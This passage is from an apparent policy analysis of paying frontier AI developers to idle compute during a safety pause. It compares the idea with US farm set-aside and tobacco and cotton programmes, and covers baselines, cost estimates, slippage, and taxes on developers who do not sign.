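At that rate, a developer with 100 units of compute today had 25 a year ago, about 6 the year before and fewer than 2 the year before that. Its average for the preceding five years is 6.7. A 15 percent cut from that base would let it run 5.7 units, so it would have to switch off 94 percent of its compute. No developer would sign such a contract, and the extra rule in the 1985 act would not help, because it can only lower the base. A more recent base period would be better, but even the level of three months ago is 29 percent below today's. Any base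 the parties choose will also become outdated if compute keeps growing during the contract.

One substitute is the compute that a developer plans to have. This comes closest to what the government wants to know, which is how much the company would have used without a contract. It is also the easiest to inflate, and hard to pin down even when nobody is inflating it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542 billion to $567 billion, taken from the prospectus the company published in October for its stock market listing. A week later, an amended prospectus gave $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute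 payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026). The figures cover different dates and different kinds of agreement, so a contract based on plans would have to specify which agreements count. It would do best to count only firm orders with delivery dates and a real penalty for cancelling.

It is harder to fabricate a claim about installed chips, because an inspector can check them. But a count on a given day leaves out chips due for delivery the following week, and developers who know the day in advance have a reason to rush installation. Chips could also be counted twice when one company owns them and another rents them. Anthropic, for example, rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the first three build AI products of their own. If Amazon and Anthropic could each include the same chip in their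 base, the government would pay twice for switching it off.

Audited budgets would draw on records that companies already have to keep, but they measure money rather than compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year deals. A base in dollars would reward the company for paying those higher prices. Audited figures are also late. According to Forlini, $5.6 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year fell in the second quarter, a rise of about two thirds from the first. No auditor had yet signed off on either quarter's figures.

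The most workable base probably combines them. It would count the chips installed on a fixed date, converted into computing power, plus firm deliveries due during the contract, and use the accounts to check that the company is paying for what it claims. The fixed date should fall before anyone announces the programme, as it effectively did for farmers in 1996. Otherwise, developers who expect a paid pause could enlarge their base, as cotton growers did before 2002. They would probably not buy many extra chips to do this, since Anthropic has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Signing orders they could later cancel would be much cheaper.

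### What a one-quarter pause might cost

The third-quarter results of Anthropic and OpenAI make it possible to sketch a payment. It has three layers: the cost of idle chips, the profit a developer forgoes during the pause, and the competitive position it loses afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion and its operating expenses from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, which implies costs of $20.9 billion. Much else is guesswork, and the example rests on these assumptions:

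1. The contract lasts one quarter and idles all compute that does not serve paying customers.
2. That is 73 percent of each company's compute. Gan gives "at least 73 percent" for one laboratory, evidently Anthropic. Applying it to OpenAI is a guess.
3. Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter was $8.2 billion, the same share of revenue as in the second quarter. OpenAI's was half of its costs, or about $10.5 billion.
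4. An idle chip costs as much as a busy one, with no saving on electricity.
5. Without the pause, revenue would have grown by as many dollars as it did in the third quarter. With the pause, it does not grow. The lost sales would have earned Anthropic its adjusted operating margin of 15 percent.
6. Falling behind rivals costs each company 1 percent of its market value. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives $1.4 trillion as the value Anthropic is seeking in its listing and $1.25 trillion as the value at which OpenAI is raising money.

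| Payment for one quarter, in billions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of idle chips | $6.0 | $7.6 |
| Forgone profit | $0.8 | $0.0 |
| Lost competitive position | $14.0 | $12.5 |
| Total | $20.8 | $20.1 |

On these assumptions, the government would pay Anthropic more for a three-month pause than the company received from all its customers in the third quarter.

Paying OpenAI nothing for forgone profit because it makes none is too simple, since an extra sale can easily cover its own cost even in a company that loses money overall. If each dollar of lost sales would have left 50 cents after its own costs, the forgone profit would be $2.7 billion for Anthropic and about $1.7 billion for OpenAI. The idle-chip payment may also look odd for OpenAI, because it would cover some 70 percent of the operating loss, so the government would be taking over bills that investors had been willing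 to pay.

The layers must not overlap, or the government will pay for the same research twice. A developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, so strictly speaking it loses only the later income its research would have produced. Miller likewise measured a farmer's sacrifice by the net return on the crop and did not add the rent of the land. Reimbursing the chips replaces the part of the developer's later income that would only have covered the cost of the research. The figure for lost position must therefore cover only value beyond that cost.

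Lost position is by far the largest item and the least certain. For Anthropic, it would be $1.4 billion at 0.1 percent of market value and $70 billion at 5 percent. There is some reason to think a developer pausing alone would ask for a lot. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

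But much of this loss disappears if the rivals stop too. A companion paper to Gan's, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), divides laboratories' incentive to race into three parts: discounting (valuing early returns more than late ones), the share of the danger that falls on others, and the contest for first place. A pause by every leading developer removes the contest but still delays each company's returns. If the loss of position fell to zero in a joint pause, the bill for both companies would drop from $40.9 billion to $14.4 billion. Buying a pause from all of them is therefore much cheaper per company than buying it from one. The reverse was true of cotton, where each new signer raised the crop's price and so the income that the other signers gave up.

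Competitive bidding would hold down the price less than it could have in farming. The government could turn down a wheat farmer who asked too much and sign up his neighbour. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and each knows that the pause is worth little without it. Each can therefore ask for a share of what the government would pay to avoid a disaster, which is far more than the cost of its chips.

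Anthropic's commitments would also make idle chips cost more in a longer pause. The company has begun leasing its own data centres, and Forlini reports that rent over the five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion before interest. Spread evenly, that is about $6.3 billion a quarter, more than the whole idle-chip payment in the example. A government that covered such bills would be insuring the company against having ordered too much, so it would want to cover only orders signed before the base date.

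### If the chips may serve customers

The cost of idle chips shrinks quickly if the developer may use them for paying customers. If Anthropic sells half of the compute it takes away from research, at cost, this part of the payment falls from $6.0 billion to $3.0 billion. If it sells all of that compute at cost, this part falls to zero. If revenue exceeded the cost, the company would profit from chips that the contract forbids it to train on.

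How much of the freed computing could be sold depends on demand. The prospectus describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool", so moving it to customer use should be technically easy, though the company also warns that some of its infrastructure could turn out to be poorly suited to its needs. Using even half of the freed chips would mean selling customers about 2.4 times as much computing as before, which would almost certainly lower prices. Prices are already falling, and by Nolan's account, lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A contract could allow for uncertain earnings by reimbursing the cost of the chips minus what they earn, but the developer would then have little reason to look for customers. A fixed payment, based on a cautious estimate of what the chips can earn, would preserve the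 developer's incentive to find them.

Returning rented chips could save even more. If Anthropic let all $5.0 billion of its short-term compute lapse and counted it toward the idle share, the government would have only about $1.0 billion of unavoidable cost left to cover. This assumes the company could get out of those commitments in time and that nobody else would rent the same chips to train a model. The contract could not prevent such rentals unless it also bound the chips' owners.

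Gan's model gives a separate reason to take capacity from research and not from customers. Gan asks where a laboratory should find extra compute for safety research, and measures the services customers would lose, including the better models they would get later. When capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, customers lose less if the extra compute comes from research, even if they could use all the compute freed once research was finished. In Anthropic's accounts, the share is 73 percent or more. The result concerns moving compute to safety work, not idling it, and depends on a scenario in which the danger ends after a "takeoff period" of about 18 months at full speed.

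### Bitcoin miners in Texas

Some owners of computers already get paid to switch them off. A bitcoin mine is a warehouse of specialised chips that earn cryptocurrency by guessing repeatedly at a mathematical puzzle. The chips can stop within minutes, and the owner loses only the mining time. In Texas, a mine that has bought electricity in advance at a fixed price can sell it back when the market price jumps. The grid operator, ERCOT, also pays large users to stand ready to cut demand when supplies run short. Riot Platforms, one of the largest miners, reported $31.7 million in credits of both kinds for August 2023, a very hot month. That was more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined.

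Suppose a bitcoin mine has bought power at $30 a megawatt-hour and can use each megawatt-hour to produce $80 worth of bitcoin, a gain of $50. If the market price of power reaches $300, the mine can gain $270 by reselling the power and idling its machines. The market sets the payment, so nobody has to estimate what the mine would have earned, and an electricity meter shows whether the machines are off.

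It is doubtful that the credits cause the cut in power use, though. At $300 a megawatt-hour, a mine that had bought no power in advance would also switch off, since it would lose $220 on every megawatt-hour it used. The credits reward the miner for signing a good power contract as much as for stopping. Payments for standing ready buy a more definite benefit, because the grid operator can count on the cut before it needs it.

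The case shows that owners will idle computers for money when the pause lasts hours and they lose no lasting advantage. It is weak evidence of the price of idling an AI developer for months. Mining companies seem to find AI the better business. *Riot Platforms Soars 17% on $9.1B Anthropic Data Center Deal* (Moadel, 2026) describes former miners racing into AI infrastructure, and Riot's own deal is with Anthropic. Texas also does not rely only on payment. Under a plan described in EconoTimes' *ERCOT Plan Could Restrict Riot's Texas Bitcoin Mine* (2026), controls would start when a group of large users that includes Riot's Corsicana mine reached about 2,500 megawatts, with a ceiling of 2,720.

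### Who would pay

The simplest way to fund the payments is general taxation. Congress put $100 million of Treasury money into the 1933 programme, and a pause that lowers the risk of disaster benefits every taxpayer. The joint pause in the example would cost $14.4 billion a quarter, or about $58 billion over a year. Tax funding would also draw the strongest complaints that the payment rewards those who create the risk.

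Congress paid farmers with a processing tax on millers and spinners, and it could pay AI developers with a tax on sales of AI services. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, so raising $14.4 billion would take a levy of 53 percent of sales, even if customers did not buy any less. If half of the freed chips covered their costs by serving customers, the bill would be $7.6 billion and the levy 28 percent. If all of them did, 3 percent would be enough. Congress would have to define the tax carefully because, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 notes in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. A levy on reported revenue would therefore tax the same sale differently depending on the seller, which Congress could avoid by taxing what the customer pays.

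A sales levy also works against the contract, because it discourages the one use of the chips that makes the pause cheaper, and it would miss companies that run freely downloadable models on their own machines. A tax on the chips themselves would reach those companies too. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research. It could equally fund idling. Whichever tax it chose, Congress might keep the revenue separate from the payments. After the Supreme Court objected in 1936 that the processing tax served a particular group, the Sugar Act of 1937 sent an excise tax into the general fund and paid growers out of ordinary appropriations.

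Rival developers could pay as well. A competitor that kept going would gain part of what the pausing company lost, so it might willingly cover the loss. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by Stafford and Trager with a similar finding. If two developers are not too close in ability, the leader has an incentive to share some of its technology with the laggard if the laggard leaves the race. That would be a payment in kind, like the cotton option. To a competition authority, a private deal like this would look like a company paying a rival to leave the market, so the government would have to approve it. The deal would also leave the leader free to train, so the public would gain only if the leader took more care once it had less competition.

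### Compute prices and safety

Jensen and colleagues used a model to study a question close to whether it would take more care. In the model, several developers buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·Xp^β and safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where Xp and Xs are the compute spent on each, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow with compute. The key parameter, θ, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if nobody causes a disaster, but everyone suffers a loss if somebody does.

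The authors searched, mostly by computer, for sets of choices in which no developer would want to change its own choice while the others kept theirs. When the developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. For example, suppose α and β are both one half and every developer halves both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds of safety rise by 19 percent, because the weaker systems are so much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the lost safety work matters more.

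A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can do harm, since it may only intensify competition. Subsidising a developer much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, while subsidising one only somewhat more worried often makes things worse.

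These subsidies pay developers to use compute, whereas a pause would pay them not to. If a government pays y for every unit by which a developer stays below a fixed base, each unit the developer runs costs it the market price r plus the lost payment y. Paying identical developers to idle therefore works like a higher price of compute, and in this model it improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. Paying them to idle only performance compute would improve safety whenever θ is above zero, because weaker systems are easier to make safe and the price of safety work does not change. This is a reason to exempt safety research from the cut, if inspectors can tell it apart from other uses of compute.

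The model cannot represent a complete pause because its developers are not allowed to leave the race. It also does not tie next year's base to this year's compute. If it did, running a chip this quarter would raise the payments a developer later receives, so the true cost of running the chip would be lower than r + y, and possibly lower than r.

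## Why output falls by less than the capacity idled

Even at a fair price, a government that pays for idle capacity usually loses part of the intended cut in output to slippage, because producers get more out of the capacity they keep using. If farmers idle 20 percent of their corn land and the harvest falls by only 10 percent, slippage has offset half of the intended cut.

### Measuring slippage on American farms

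Love and Foster (1990), in *Commodity Program Slippage Rates for Corn and Wheat*, defined the slippage rate as the percentage rise in yield per acre for each 1 percent fall in the share of land planted. If A is the planted area, D the area idled under the programme and Y the average yield, the share planted is Π = A/(A + D) and the slippage rate is

s = −(ΔY/Y) ÷ (ΔΠ/Π)

A harvest is area times yield, so at a rate of 0.5, idling 1 percent of the land lowers output by about half a percent. At the same rate, idling 19 percent raises the average yield by 11 percent and lowers output by 10 percent.

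Yields also rise because of better seed, more fertiliser and good weather. To separate these influences, Love and Foster estimated eight equations together on national data for 1964 to 1986. Three equations related the yields of corn, wheat and soybeans to fertiliser use, rainfall, temperature, the share of land planted and a time trend for new technology. Three more related fertiliser use to the price of fertiliser and the expected price of the crop. The last two related the share of corn and wheat land that farmers planted to the cut the programme required and the profit from staying out of the programme. Soybeans were not in the programme, but they compete with corn for land.

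The estimated slippage rate was 29 to 37 percent for wheat and 48 to 58 percent for corn. The effect also worked in reverse when the programmes suddenly became unattractive in 1973. Farmers brought idle land back into use, which lowered the average corn yield by about 15 percent, according to the estimates.

In these results, slippage is highest for the first acres idled and declines as farmers idle more. The equation assumes this pattern, so the results are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Love and Foster tried several other forms of the equation. None fitted clearly better, so they kept the one that matched their expectation that the land left in use would become more uniform.

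Other estimates are similar but not very stable. Norton (1986), in *The Effect of Acreage Reduction Programs on the Production of Corn, Wheat, and Cotton*, found slippage of 31 percent for corn, 34 percent for wheat and 50 percent for cotton, excluding any response to higher crop prices. Herlihy and colleagues report that when she estimated the model without the restrictions that economic theory imposes, wheat's figure rose to 69 percent and corn's fell to 7 percent. Norton warned against applying a single slippage rate to all conditions.

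Herlihy and colleagues also counted a loss from idled land that would not have grown the crop anyway. Some farmers, for instance, could meet the requirement with land that was already fallow. In 1986 farmers idled 20.4 million acres of wheat land. Returning all of it to wheat at the average yield would have added 16.4 million tonnes to the harvest. Herlihy and colleagues assumed that only three quarters of it would go back to wheat and that the average yield would drop from 34.4 to 32.4 bushels an acre, which reduced the figure to 10.2 million tonnes.

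### Where the extra yield came from

Love and Foster list four causes of slippage:

- Farmers idle their least productive land.
- They spread the same family labour and management over fewer acres.
- They use more fertiliser and other inputs on the land they still plant, because the programme raises crop prices or because their future payments depend on their yields.
- They adopt new technology sooner, especially technology that raises the yield of each acre.

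The published rates cover only poor land and spare labour, whose effects cannot be separated in national figures. They exclude any extra planting by farmers outside the programme when the price rises.

Idling poor land probably accounts for less than half of the effect. It could produce a slippage rate of 50 percent by itself only if the idled land yielded half as much as the average. Herlihy and colleagues cite a study by Weisgerber, who estimated that the land idled in 1966 was 82 percent as productive as land in use for corn, 90 percent for wheat and 80 percent for cotton. Poor land would then explain a slippage rate of about 18 percent for corn.

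Hoag, Babcock and Foster (1991), in *Field-Level Measurement of Land Productivity and Program Slippage*, sampled farms in six North Carolina counties and laid soil maps over aerial photographs to estimate each field's corn yield under average management. They then checked which fields the farmers had idled between 1985 and 1988. The idled land was about 98 percent as productive as the land in corn. If every farmer had idled his worst fields first, average yields would have risen by 5.4 percent, but most farmers gave up more than half of that gain. The authors suggest that a field's size, shape, location and place in the crop rotation also affected whether farmers idled it.

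The 98 percent may be too high. About 59 percent of the idled land lay in fields that farmers had only partly idled, and the data do not show whether they chose the least productive parts. The study also covers only one state. Still, 2 percent is far below Love and Foster's 48 to 58 percent. This suggests that most slippage in corn came from what farmers did on the land they kept planting, which a contract that grades land by quality would not stop.

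### New cropland and the Conservation Reserve

A farmer can also replace idled land by ploughing up pasture. With less land in crops, another acre of crops is worth more to him, so converting pasture may become profitable.

Wu (2000) estimated in *Slippage Effects of The Conservation Reserve Program* that for every 100 acres retired under the programme in the central United States, farmers converted 20 acres of other land to crops. This offset 9 percent of the programme's reduction in water erosion and 14 percent of its reduction in wind erosion.

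Bucholtz and Roberts (2002), in *Slippage or Spurious Correlation*, thought the relationship was coincidental. Most of the retired land was of poor quality, and poor land moves in and out of farming anyway, so a region with a lot of it will have many retirements and many conversions even if neither causes the other. When they compared changes over time instead of differences between regions, they found little or no new planting of commodity crops, but some new hay, mostly on former pasture.

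Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, reproduced Wu's result, corrected what they considered its statistical faults and found "no convincing evidence of slippage". Wu (2005) replied that the programme's rules and a statistical test both contradicted their main objection. The test assumed that soil erodibility is related to land conversion only through its effect on land retirement. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) answered that erodibility is probably related to conversion in other ways, so the test could not settle the matter.

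Data on individual farms give Wu's mechanism some support. Uchida (2014), in *Indirect Land Use Effects of Conservation*, followed farms of constant size through the censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992, before and after the programme began. The average participant converted 14 percent of its uncropped land to crops after enrolling, and farms with more uncropped land contributed more to slippage. This figure is not comparable with Wu's 20 acres per 100 because Wu measured against land retired, not uncropped land. Some replacement within participating farms therefore seems likely, but its size is unsettled. *Conservation, the Farm Bill, and US Agri-Environmental Policy* (Choices magazine, 2014), however, still presented 20 acres per 100 as an econometric finding.

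### Set-aside in Europe

The European Community made set-aside a condition of its main crop payments in 1992. At the time, The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported a forecast that a nominal set-aside of 15 percent would reduce the crop area by only 8 or 9 percent. When Brussels later proposed lowering the rate to 5 percent for 2004–05, up to 200,000 hectares could have returned to use in Britain. At average yields that land would have grown 1.4 million tonnes of cereals, but the British government expected significantly less, according to the UK Parliament's *Set Aside*.

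Farmers could also choose between idling different land each year and idling the same land every year. In a model by Rygnestad and Fraser (1996), farmers strongly tended to pick whichever option reduced output less.

Fraser (2001), in *Using Principal-Agent Theory to Deal with Output Slippage*, proposed paying farmers more to idle good land. In his example, a farm has equal areas of good, average and bad land, yielding 10, 8 and 5 tonnes a hectare, and must idle a third of its land. If the payment is the same everywhere, the farmer idles the bad land and the harvest falls by 22 percent. Fraser's revised payments are 700 for a hectare of good land, 532 for average and 301 for bad. An honest farmer then does slightly better by idling the good land, which cuts the harvest by 43 percent.

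But the higher payment gives the farmer a reason to claim that he has idled good land when he has idled bad. By Fraser's figures, idling bad land instead raises his profit from crops by about 398. If inspectors check half of all farms and cheats lose the whole payment, the expected penalty is 350. Cheating therefore pays on average, but in the example the farmer's dislike of risk keeps him honest. A farmer half as averse to risk would cheat. Inspectors would also have to check the quality of the idle land, not just its area.

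Grading land does not prevent heavier use of fertiliser. In *Unintended consequences of environmental policies*, Chakir and Thomas (2020) studied farms in the Meuse area of eastern France from 2006 to 2010. They found that a subsidy for idle land can encourage farmers to use more fertiliser and pesticide on the rest, and calculated that a tax on those inputs could offset the increase.

### Halving a developer's compute

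The counterpart of yield in AI research is progress per unit of compute. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the compute a developer devotes to it. Halving the compute then reduces the pace by about 29 percent, to 1/√2 of its original level, and progress per unit of compute rises by about 41 percent.

By Love and Foster's measure, this is a slippage rate of 50 percent, which is within their range for corn. More generally, if research pace is proportional to compute raised to a power ε, the slippage rate is 1 − ε. The table shows the fall in pace for three values of ε.

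| Research compute idled | ε = 0.25 (slippage 75%) | ε = 0.5 (slippage 50%) | ε = 0.75 (slippage 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| 75% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 44% | 68% | 82% |

If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, a government that wants to halve the pace has to buy out three quarters of the research compute. The last units idled slow research much more than the first, so if every unit has the same price, small cuts achieve less slowdown per dollar than large ones.

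*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) lists the square root among the assumed parameters of its takeoff model and does not estimate it. The match with corn is therefore a coincidence and isn't evidence for either figure.

Growth in compute weakens the cut further. Gan considers a developer that would need 18 months at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Halving the share of its compute that goes to research delays it by 4.1 months. The same cut would delay it by 7.5 months if its total compute did not grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, which is another reason to fix a limit as an absolute amount.

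### How far compute limits AI research

Whether the true exponent is closer to 0.25 or 1 depends largely on how easily researchers can replace compute with thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other, and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a developer short of chips could make up much of the loss with more or better researchers. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, and its elasticity is close to zero. In that case, if compute is the scarce input, halving it would roughly halve the pace of research, with almost no slippage. The paper notes that data are limited, especially on research compute and wages.

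Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the effect more directly. He catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Researchers could have developed half of the innovations with only eight Nvidia H100 chips, less than a thousandth of the hardware used to train frontier models in 2025. Nine needed negligible compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. By the square-root rule, a thousandfold cut in compute would slow research by 97 percent, rather than by the half that Barnett's sample suggests.

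That comparison probably exaggerates the slippage. Barnett counts every innovation equally, and his figures leave out failed experiments, most later tests at large scale, methods that companies keep secret, and everything after pretraining. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and caps near that level might slow research. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ones sooner. Barnett concluded that only very tight caps would slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

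These estimates mostly describe research by people, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, and compute for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also notes that compute for experiments could strongly complement research labour and so hold back progress, although its model leaves this out.

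Automating AI research could make an idling contract more effective. A farmer who idles half his land still has all his labour for the other half, and a developer that switches off half its chips keeps all its human staff. But if AI systems do most of the research, switching off half the chips also removes up to half of the researchers, because the same chips run both the researchers and their experiments. The developer then has much less fixed labour to concentrate on the remaining chips. It could still drop its least useful projects first, so some slippage would remain.

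### Old chips, busy staff and stored data

Idling old chips is like idling poor land. In the earlier example, a developer that switches off the slower 30 percent of its chips loses only 15 percent of its computing power, and on the square-root rule its research slows by 8 percent. If the cut is measured in computing power instead of chips, a 30 percent cut slows research by 16 percent. The contract should also exclude chips that are broken or due for retirement, as farm officials should have excluded land that was already fallow.

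Paying developers by the computing power they idle creates Fraser's incentive to cheat, since a developer could report new chips as idle while idling old ones. Inspectors would have to identify the chips, not just count the racks that are switched off. A large company may be less afraid of an occasional penalty than a farmer would be, so the penalty for a false report should be much larger than one payment.

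A developer can concentrate its researchers' effort on the computing power it still uses, even if that power is measured accurately. The same researchers can spend more time designing each experiment, cancel the least promising ones and give the main training run the best data. This is probably the hardest kind of slippage to prevent by contract, because a company can always say that it has become more careful. The government could require the developer to move named researchers to published safety work, though they could still talk to their old colleagues. It would be simpler to expect the slippage and pay for a larger cut in computing power.

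A developer may also move chips from serving customers to research, as a farmer may plough up pasture to plant crops. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, 70 for research and 30 for customers, and agrees to idle 20 of the research units. If it then moves 10 units from customers to research, its research compute falls to 60 instead of 50. Uchida suggests restricting what participants do with the rest of their land, and marking down bids from farms with a lot of uncropped land. For AI, the equivalent restriction is a cap on total research compute, like the one felipecalerof proposes.

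An AI developer can use data as a farmer uses fertiliser, to raise the output of the capacity still in use. If the developer stockpiles generated data before the contract begins, as the AI Futures Project fears, it can get more out of each training run the contract still allows. It can also keep collecting ideas and human-written data during the contract. Similarly, a field left idle for a year keeps more moisture and nutrients and yields more the next year.

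Starting the restrictions on the day the government announces them would leave less time for stockpiling. The contract could also require the developer to declare its stock of generated data when it signs, and limit how much of that data each permitted run may use, as the cotton contract limited fertiliser per acre. But files are far easier to hide than fertiliser, so this term would be hard to enforce. Payments should not depend on how capable the developer's models are, because the developer would then gain by improving them, as farmers did when higher yields brought larger payments.

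### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

New technology causes the most serious slippage under a limit on the size of training runs. Each improvement in algorithms lets a developer train a better model with the same number of operations. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a contract halves the compute in a developer's largest run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the developer can match its old result after about eight months. If they improve sixtyfold, it needs only two months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after one year to keep capability constant at the slower rate, and to about 2 × 10^22 at the faster one. After two years at the faster rate, it would have to be below 3 × 10^20,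 only about seven times the compute used in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A limit that low would cover much ordinary university research.

The contract would slow some of this progress, because developers would have less compute for testing new methods. But people outside the contract also develop new methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some advances do not depend on large amounts of compute, so even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. Improvements that researchers find on small models often help large ones too.

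A contract for more than a few months would therefore need a limit that falls on a schedule, with a way to lower it faster after an unexpected advance. An automatic reduction would be better than renegotiation, because a developer that had just found a more efficient method would have good reason to delay talks. The government could also pay developers not to work on more efficient training, but inspectors would find that promise much harder to check than idle chips. Without it, a developer could end the pause with better methods ready for the chips it had switched off.

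## Producers who do not sign

Even a contract with no slippage can fail if some producers don't sign it. A non-signer keeps his whole field in crops and sells at a price that his neighbours' idle land has raised. In the earlier cotton example, such a farm sold $1,000 worth of cotton instead of $650, and the farmer could spend the extra money on planting more.

### Why signers wanted a tax

Farmers who had signed resented those who profited without signing, and in 1934 they got Congress to act. The first cotton programme had also disappointed officials. Farmers ploughed up a quarter of the 1933 crop but still harvested 13.2 million bales, more than the year before. TIME blamed good weather and farmers' subterfuges, and reported early in 1934 that the Southern Railway had hauled four times as much fertiliser as a year earlier. Cavers, in *Production Control by Taxation*, traced the pressure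 to make the programme compulsory to fears that fewer acres would not mean less cotton and that a voluntary programme would collapse if non-signers could profit from their neighbours' restraint.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, had made his programme voluntary and hesitated to compel anyone. He sent cotton growers 50,000 questionnaires about a tax on excess cotton. Half came back, and of the first 7,000 replies his staff counted, more than 80 percent strongly favoured the tax and 2 percent clearly opposed it. Growers who wanted the tax may have been more likely to reply, but the margin was large. Congress passed the Bankhead Cotton Control Act in April.

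The law taxed ginning, which separates cotton fibre from the seed, at half the average market price and never less than 5 cents a pound. It exempted ten million bales in the first season, and officials divided this amount among states, counties and farms according to past production. A farmer received tax-free certificates only if he agreed to the Secretary's limits on production, but he did not have to sign a rental contract. To set a non-signer's exemption, officials multiplied his past output by the share of their base that signers in his county could plant. In an example from Cavers, signers may plant 62 percent, so a non-signer with a base of 10,000 pounds starts with 6,200 pounds, which officials scale down to 5,000 to fit the county's total. He could legally grow more, but with cotton at 12 cents a pound he would owe 6 cents in tax on every extra pound.

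Senator John Bankhead's first bill would have banned ginning above the quota. Cavers thought Congress might have chosen a tax instead because a ban would have tempted farmers to bootleg their surplus. The gin was a good place to enforce either measure, because all cotton had to be ginned and officials could watch about 13,000 ginneries more easily than they could watch fields.

The tax applied in 1934 without a vote. It could run for a second season only if the President found that the emergency was continuing and if two thirds of the people with a right to grow cotton, including owners, tenants and sharecroppers, favoured it. The growers approved it.

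Tobacco contracts already limited pounds as well as acres, so growers had only the non-signers to worry about. Bowers and colleagues credit the contract signers with securing the Kerr-Smith Tobacco Control Act of June 1934. The act taxed the first sale of most kinds of tobacco, and Wallace set the rate at 25 percent, the lowest the law allowed. Signers received warrants that covered the tax on their allotments. After the first season, the tax could apply to a type of tobacco only if growers who controlled three quarters of the land voted for it, and they voted for it overwhelmingly.

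Cavers calculated the tax's effect on two farms, each with ten acres that normally yield 700 pounds an acre. The farmer who signs the contract rents three acres to the government.

| | Signer | Non-signer, no tax | Non-signer, 25 percent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco sold | 4,900 lb | 7,000 lb | 7,000 lb |
| Sales at 20 cents a pound | $980 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Government payments | $175 | $0 | $0 |
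| Tax | $0 | $0 | −$350 |
| Total | $1,155 | $1,400 | $1,050 |

Without the tax, the non-signer takes in $245 more than the signer. With it, he takes in $105 less and also spends at least $45 more on fertiliser. To match the signer, he would need about 8,000 pounds from his ten acres, 14 percent above normal. Wallace said the tax would leave non-signers roughly where they would have been without the programme, while a congressman from Ohio called it prohibitive. On these figures, the tax was a strong deterrent, though a lucky or skilful grower could still come out ahead without signing.

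It is hard to tell how well the cotton tax worked. By late 1934, according to TIME, 1,004,000 planters had signed contracts, while the planters of some 6 million acres had refused. Those acres were about 15 percent of the 40 million from which the AAA had planned its cut. But drought had struck west of the Mississippi, and TIME reported a forecast of only 9.2 million bales. The whole crop would have fit within the tax exemption, so the season hardly tested the limit.

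### Wheat and cotton abroad

The United States could not tax foreign farmers. For wheat, 22 countries instead concluded an agreement in London in August 1933. The version reprinted in *Texts of the Agreements of 1933, 1942, 1948, and 1949* (1949) mainly limits exports. Importing countries promised not to encourage more wheat growing at home and not to take advantage of the exporters' restraint. The Soviet Union declined to promise anything about production and left its export quota to later talks.

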